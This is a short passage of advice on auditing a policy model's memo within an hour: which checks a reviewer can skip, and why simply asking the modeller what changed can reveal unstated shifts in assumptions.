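The reviewer can skip the m-value, the repeated questions to the AI system and any attempt to rebuild the model. They can also skip the hindsight check unless the memo blames somebody. If the ministry is about to write a rule into law, an hour isn't enough, and the reviewer should say so.

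A short audit done before February 2026 would have missed one important fault, because the paper did not state explicitly that the voluntary measures had moved as well. The regulator learned this by asking Ferguson. Sending the modeller the question "What exactly did you change?" takes two minutes, although the answer may not arrive within the hour.
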